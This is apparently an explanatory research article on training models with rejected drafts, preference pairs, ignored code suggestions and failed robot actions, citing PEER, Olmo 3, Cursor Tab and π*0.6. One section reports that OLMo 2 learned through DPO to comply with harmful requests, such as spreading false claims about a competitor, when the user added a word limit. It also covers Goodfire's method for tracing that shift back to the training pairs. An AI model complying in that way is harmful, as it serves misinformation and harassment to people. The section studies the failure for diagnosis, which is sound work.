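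Wikipedia supplies real explanations, since editors can leave a comment with each change. In *PEER*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about five million Wikipedia edits. It learned to write the revised text from the old text, which served only as input. It could also receive the editor's comment, as a plan for the edit, and passages from relevant documents. The table shows how often versions of the model with different inputs exactly reproduced an editor's revision.

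| Input | Exact matches |
| --- | --- |
| Old text only | 13.5% |
| Old text and documents | 18.0% |
| Old text and comment | 19.8% |
| Old text, comment and documents | 23.1% |

A comment therefore helped a model predict the revision, as expected if the old text alone doesn't make the editor's purpose clear. Some of the gain may have come from comments that revealed the edit, for instance by naming the word that the editor corrected. A prediction that differs from the actual revision isn't necessarily wrong, because there are usually several good ways to revise a paragraph.

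Schick and colleagues also trained a separate model to turn a revised text back into its earlier version, so this model learned to imitate replaced drafts directly. They used it to create artificial drafts of news articles and forum questions, for which they had no edit histories to train on, then trained the main model to turn those drafts back into the originals. The share of changes that matched real edits rose from 21.3% to 23.3% on news and from 4.4% to 8.1% on gardening questions. Because only the separate model wrote drafts, the main model could learn to repair their faults without learning to produce them.

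### Recording authors as they write

*ScholaWrite* comes closer than Wikipedia to a record of authors' own discards, because Wikipedia editors often revise one another's work. It records 61,504 writing actions by graduate students who produced five computer science preprints over four months. Annotators sorted the actions into 15 intentions, such as generating ideas or improving clarity. In 57% of writing sessions, a student pursued at least three of these intentions.

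In one test, models predicted a writer's next intention from the text so far. A small model trained on the records scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.41 for GPT-5 without such training. Writing new text accounts for 57.4% of all the actions, so a program that always predicted it would score about 0.42, no worse than GPT-5.

The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate individual steps, given the text before a change and the writer's intention. They then had it revise four abstracts from award-winning papers, 100 times each. Compared with the untrained model, it moved between planning, drafting and revising in a more human way, and it used more intentions per abstract, an average of 9.75 compared with 6.75. But all three human evaluators judged the untrained model's writing more fluent and coherent. The trained model also carried out its stated intention less often,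 in about 16 of 100 steps compared with 38.

The likely cause is that most of the training targets were unfinished prose. Each records the text just after a change, when a sentence may be only half written. A model that imitates these steps learns to leave sentences unfinished, but may not learn to return and complete them. Training on the differences between completed drafts might avoid this problem, but would lose the order in which the author made the changes.

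### Changed aims and worse revisions

A revision can replace a draft that had nothing wrong with it. *NewsEdits* (2021) collected 4.6 million published versions of nearly 1.3 million news articles, and *NewsEdits 2.0* (2024) sorted edits between versions into factual, narrative and stylistic updates. Suppose a newspaper accurately reports three injuries after a train crash, then an hour later changes the number to five. A developer who treats the two versions as a preference pair rewards the model for writing "five", which teaches it nothing about good reporting.

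Authors also change their aims. A novelist may cut a good comic scene because the book has become a tragedy, and a student may shorten a clear explanation to meet a page limit. Training on these pairs of drafts and revisions would teach a model to avoid comedy or explanation unless the prompt mentioned the new aim.

Sometimes the later version is worse. In *Learning From Revisions* (2021), two of the researchers compared 315 pairs of successive versions of claims from online debates. They judged 93% of the revisions to be improvements and 2% to be worse. The true share of improvements could be somewhat lower, because they knew which version came later and expected it to be better.

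Those claims also came from a site with moderators. Writers working alone may do less well, and *To Revise or Not to Revise* (2023) notes that they can fail to improve a text because they lack the skill. Schick and colleagues handled bad Wikipedia edits by removing any that someone later reversed, but private drafts rarely have a second editor to reverse bad changes.

### Choosing among similar photographs

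Photographs have less of this ambiguity because people often take several nearly identical shots and keep one. The shots share a subject and purpose, so there are fewer possible explanations for the choice.

Chang, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Triage for a Photo Series*, collected 15,545 unedited photos from personal albums, in 5,953 series. They asked people other than the photographers to compare the photos within each series, then used the answers to train models to predict which photo people prefer. A parent who took the photos might keep a slightly blurred one because it is the only one in which a child is laughing at a grandparent, but a stranger would probably pick the sharp one.

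In *Series Photo Selection via Multi-view Graph Learning* (2022), Huang, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on the same collection. It passes both photos in a pair through identical networks and compares the results. Besides the features that a standard image network finds, it uses simpler measurements such as the distribution of colours. It picked the preferred photo in 74.7% of test pairs. The kind of network that Chang and colleagues used, retrained on the same split of the data, did so in 72.3%.

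These figures may be closer to the highest achievable than they appear, because viewers disagree with each other, as annotators of creative writing do. A model can learn average taste from such data, but not what a particular photographer wants.

Later projects have the same limitation or delete the rejected shots. For *Fine-grained Image Aesthetic Assessment* (2026), five annotators reviewed every series of similar images before it was ranked. *Real-time Burst Photo Selection Using a Light-Head Adversarial Network* (2018) describes a phone system that records frames just before and after the user presses the shutter, keeps the one it ranks highest and deletes the others. If phones do this routinely, any record of which shots survived will reflect the model's rankings as well as the owner's preferences.

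*Where Does Personalization Reside in Photo Editing?* (2026) examines a photographer's own decisions, using 5,325 adjusted photographs from one professional's private catalogues. The study predicts six settings that apply to a whole picture, including exposure and contrast. It leaves out local adjustments, which the photographer had made to about two-thirds of the photographs. The data show how the photographer edited these pictures but not which other shots the photographer rejected in favor of them.

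### The market for unused footage

Bloomberg Law's *YouTubers Are Selling Their Unused Video Footage to AI Companies* reported in January 2025 that OpenAI, Google, the AI video company Moonvalley and several others were paying hundreds of creators for unpublished video. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Google are buying YouTubers' unpublished videos*, ordinary unused clips sold for $1 to $2 a minute, while 4K footage, drone video and 3D animation cost up to $4. Brokers such as Troveo AI and Calliope Networks handled the licensing.

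Creators often earned thousands of dollars per deal, which implies a lot of footage. At $2 a minute, $5,000 buys almost 42 hours.

Buyers valued the footage because it hadn't appeared anywhere else online, so their competitors were unlikely to have it. Much of it may have no faults. A travel video might use ten seconds of a two-minute drone shot, and the remaining 110 seconds could be just as good. A developer who trains a video generator to imitate this footage is mostly adding new scenes to the training data, not examples of bad film-making.

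The prices show what the footage was worth to buyers, but not whether it improved their models or taught them anything about editing. Measuring its general value would require training two copies of a video model, one with the outtakes and the other with an equal length of comparable published footage. To test whether outtakes teach a model to choose between takes, a developer would also need the finished videos, with each unused take matched to the one the creator chose. The finished videos are often public, so creators could supply these pairs fairly easily. They could also add a short note on why they left each take out, which would be especially useful when both takes are good.

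## Released models and products trained on rejected material

Developers have trained a family of open language models, a code editor's suggestion system and a laundry-folding robot on rejected material, and published their methods. Each developer reports an improvement, but most of the comparisons change several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the rejected material. An outside audit of an earlier model in the same language-model family traced a harmful behavior to that model's preference pairs.

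### A strong model's answers over a weak one's

Olmo 3 is a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes a large-scale use of the method that Geng and colleagues tested. For each prompt, Qwen3 32B generated the chosen response, and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size, generated the rejected one. Nobody compared the two responses to decide which was better. The developers filtered only the chosen responses, because a wrong answer among the rejected ones might provide a useful contrast. The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, used 200,000 prompts.

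To test the effect of leaving out the rejected responses, the developers also trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter development model with SFT on the chosen responses alone and another with DPO on the full pairs.

| Training | Average of ten tests | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 70.3 | 58.8 | 79.7 |
| SFT on chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 76.0 |
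| DPO on pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 75.2 |

SFT lowered all ten scores, while DPO raised seven of them. *Olmo 3* suggests that the chosen responses were worse than the examples the model had already learned from. Unsuitable settings for the extra SFT could also have contributed to the drop. Qwen3 32B scored higher than the student on every test, so this isn't a case of two weak teachers improving a stronger student.

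The benefit of DPO persisted after later RL. After 1,000 steps of RL, a model first trained with DPO averaged 74.1, compared with 71.9 for one trained without DPO, although each figure comes from a single run.

For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning, the developers compared several sources of pairs:

| Preference data | Average of nine tests |
| --- | --- |
| None | 51.9 |
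| Data from the previous generation, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Responses from newer models, judged by GPT-4.1 | 55.4 |
| The same, always including weak models | 56.3 |
| The same, always rejecting the worst response | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| The last two combined | 60.4 |

Newer models and a better judge brought no improvement at first. The developers think most of the responses were too good, which left little contrast between the chosen and rejected ones. Always using the worst response as the rejected one then added 1.1 points, apparently without changing the chosen responses. This is fairly direct evidence that the rejected responses matter, though the effect is small. Combining the two sources added another 2.8 points, but about 70% of that gain came from one reasoning test, BIG-Bench Hard.

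### Quality or style?

A model trained to prefer a larger Qwen model's responses over a smaller one's could learn to imitate the larger model's style instead of its quality. In a fifth of the Qwen pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat prompts and longer conversations, the Olmo developers therefore kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some test scores at first but produced a better model after reinforcement learning.

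Length is only one possible shortcut. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well any such feature predicts which response is the chosen one. If the feature appears in a share p_c of the larger model's responses and p_r of the smaller model's, a guess based on that feature alone is right with probability

½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

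If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 75% of the time. More data from the same two models won't help, because the new pairs contain the same shortcut. Using a larger pool of models can weaken the shortcut, since a model that often uses bullet points will sometimes write the rejected response.

Curci and colleagues regenerated an OLMo 2 preference dataset using several fixed pairs of models, including Qwen3 32B and 0.6B. Training on the original data, which came from many models and a judge, raised a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model's average score by 4.8 points. Training on data from the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Yet the models trained on fixed-pair data became much better at distinguishing chosen responses from rejected ones, which suggests that they had learned a shortcut.

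This result conflicts with *Olmo 3*, where a fixed pair beat the older data by about two points. Both results could be right, because the prompts differed, as did the students' size and earlier training. The best Olmo 3 mixture combined the fixed pair with judged responses from many models, which is consistent with either result.

Curci and colleagues also drew responses from nine models without using a judge. Three of four students improved more than they had with fixed pairs. But they ranked the nine models partly by their scores on IFEval, which was also one of the final tests and showed some of the largest gains. Better examples of following instructions could explain part of the improvement.

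Hugging Face used a very similar method for SmolLM 3, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by one of Olmo 3's developers. In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, a later release, preference training raised the MATH score from 74.4 to 86.6 but lowered the safety score from 92.1 to 88.9. Ai2 introduced a newer model, Olmo Hybrid, in March 2026.

### Good refusals among the rejects

OLMo 2 7B shows how preference training can damage safety. After SFT, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the original request but complied 95% of the time when the user added a 50-word limit. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, found the same pattern across 120 real user prompts that combined a harmful request with an instruction about length, tone or format.

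OLMo 2's developers collected answers to each prompt from a subset of 20 language models. GPT-4o scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response, and a random one of the others became the rejected response. The full dataset had about 378,000 pairs.

To find the pairs responsible, Goodfire's researchers followed these steps:

1. They found 150 prompts on which only the model trained with DPO complied.
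2. For each prompt, they fed both models' responses to the SFT model and subtracted its average internal activity on the refusal from its activity on the compliant answer. The average of these differences gave a direction associated with the harmful change.
3. For each training pair, they subtracted the activity on the rejected response from the activity on the chosen one.
4. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference pointed in the harmful direction.

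In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused. The researchers then changed the data and repeated DPO from the SFT model:

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful responses |
| --- | --- |
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap chosen and rejected in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair involving four of the 20 models | 84% |

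The last figure isn't directly comparable with the others. If all 20 models contributed equally, removing four would discard about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% in the first row. Goodfire also tried several ways of choosing the four models, and 84% is the best result.

If the labels are wrong, swapping them should work better than removing the pairs. A pair that prefers compliance to refusal pushes the model towards compliance. Removing the pair only stops that push, while swapping its labels pushes the model towards refusal. If the labels were unrelated to the harmful behaviour, swapping them should have brought no extra benefit.

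This shows that the labels helped cause the behaviour, but not that they were wrong, because swapping correct labels could also make a model refuse more, including when it shouldn't. The evidence for mistakes has to come from the pairs themselves. In one highly ranked pair, GPT-4o chose a poem mocking a public figure's appearance over a refusal. In one of the lowest-ranked pairs, it chose a refusal over an elaborate insult aimed at an annoying person. A consistent standard would probably reverse one of those choices.

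The word limit may have mattered because a judge that rewards following instructions may score a refusal lower. This is a guess, and adding instruction-following to an AI judge's ranking of the pairs did not help Goodfire find the harmful ones.

Removal and swapping both made the models slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, and swapping also slightly lowered mathematics scores. More than a third of the harmful responses remained after removal. Some could come from similar pairs further down the ranking, and others from likelihood displacement.

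Newer Olmo data has a similar problem. Goodfire later found that DPO on Dolci, the Olmo 3 preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs, improved general performance but made models less robust to certain harmful requests. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) reports that safety-related values in Olmo 3 7B Instruct rose during SFT and fell during DPO. The model's overall safety score barely changed during DPO (from 89.5 to 89.9), so a broad safety test may miss changes like these.

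Goodfire's later audit also found behaviors that developers would be unlikely to test for. Ai2 reports that preference training made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

### Suggestions that programmers ignored

The code editor Cursor uses reinforcement learning to train its Tab model on suggestions that programmers have accepted or rejected, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. The model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept. It handles more than 400 million requests a day.

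In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. The model's expected reward is highest when it makes a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the possibility of further edits elsewhere in the code.

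The training is on-policy. Cursor releases a new version to users, collects their responses and uses them for the next training step. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours.

A rejection is a noisy sign of poor quality. A programmer may reject correct code because they plan to solve the problem another way, or may type the same code without looking at the suggestion. Jackson and colleagues point out that sometimes even a model with perfect knowledge couldn't predict what the user will do next. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which describes an open reproduction of the method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Even a perfect suggestion therefore counts as rejected if the programmer is interrupted for longer than that. Acceptance is noisy too, since people sometimes accept code and then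 delete it.

Cursor can tolerate much of this noise, because a correct suggestion that the programmer doesn't want is still a distraction. But the model learns what a programmer is likely to accept at that moment, which is different from learning what good code looks like.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49, down from 70. The product is less distracting, but the improvement could come almost entirely from the model learning when to show nothing.

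### Better and worse actions by a robot

The robotics company Physical Intelligence trains on failures by labelling individual actions. Its model π*0.6 controls a robot's arms using camera images and a written instruction. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (*π*0.6*, 2025) trained it to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes took control to correct a mistake.

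A second model, the value function, learned from these attempts to estimate how many steps remained before the robot would finish. It treats likely failure as equivalent to a very large number of steps. An action's advantage is the reduction in that estimate minus the steps the robot actually used:

advantage = estimate before − estimate after − steps used

In a made-up example, the estimate starts at 100 steps. If the robot works for 50 steps and the estimate falls to 30, the advantage is 100 − 30 − 50 = 20, so the robot has made better progress than expected. If it drops the shirt and the estimate falls only to 90 after the same 50 steps, the advantage is −40.

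Actions that score above a threshold get the text label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The model learns to imitate all of them, with the label as part of its input. In use, the robot gets the positive label. Training on a draft labelled "wordy" and a revision labelled "tight" works the same way, except that here the labels apply to short stretches of an attempt. So a failed attempt can supply good examples from before the shirt fell, and a slow success can supply bad ones. The developers always labelled human corrections as positive.

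The final model completed more than twice as many espresso and varied laundry tasks per hour as a version trained on demonstrations, and it failed about half as often. It also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

In a narrower test, the developers tried to stop the robot from folding a T-shirt with its collar face down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without human corrections or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time. Imitating the labelled failures evidently did little harm here. A flaw tied to a label can return when the label is used again, as happened in the inoculation experiments, but people who ask a robot to fold laundry need not have control over the advantage label.

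*π0.7* (2026) introduces a newer model in the series, which it describes as a steerable, general-purpose model for robots.

### Training on accepted material alone

These cases show that the methods can work outside small experiments, on hundreds of thousands of preference pairs, millions of daily suggestions and real robots. But they are weak evidence of how often the methods work, because companies have little reason to publish their failures.

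A developer would need a matching model trained without the rejected material to measure what that material contributes. *Olmo 3* comes closest, but its comparison changes the training method as well as the data. The comparison also can't separate the effect of bad reasoning in the weak model's answers from that of differences in style. Repeating DPO with the rejected answers rewritten to match the chosen ones in length and formatting would help separate the two.

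If Cursor gave rejected suggestions a reward of zero instead of −0.25, the expected reward for showing a suggestion would be 0.75p, where p is the probability of acceptance. That is positive whenever acceptance is possible, so the model would learn to make suggestions all the time. The rejections are therefore essential to teaching this model when to show nothing. This calculation doesn't show whether they also improve the code it suggests. Cursor could test that by having models trained with and without the penalty write code for the same requests, including those on which the model trained with it would normally show nothing.

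Amin and colleagues did not compare π*0.6 with a version trained only on the actions labelled positive, using the same starting model and the same amount of training. They did compare their method with advantage-weighted regression, which uses the same robot data but gives poor actions little weight. Advantage-weighted regression reached a reasonable success rate on simple laundry but worked much more slowly. This suggests that the poor actions were useful, but the comparison started from a different version of the model, so some of π*0.6's improvement could still come from training on its own successes.

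OLMo 2 may have learned to comply with offensive requests from the accepted material. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone might teach the same habit, since some of those responses comply with such requests. If it didn't, the habit would depend on the comparison with the rejected refusals.
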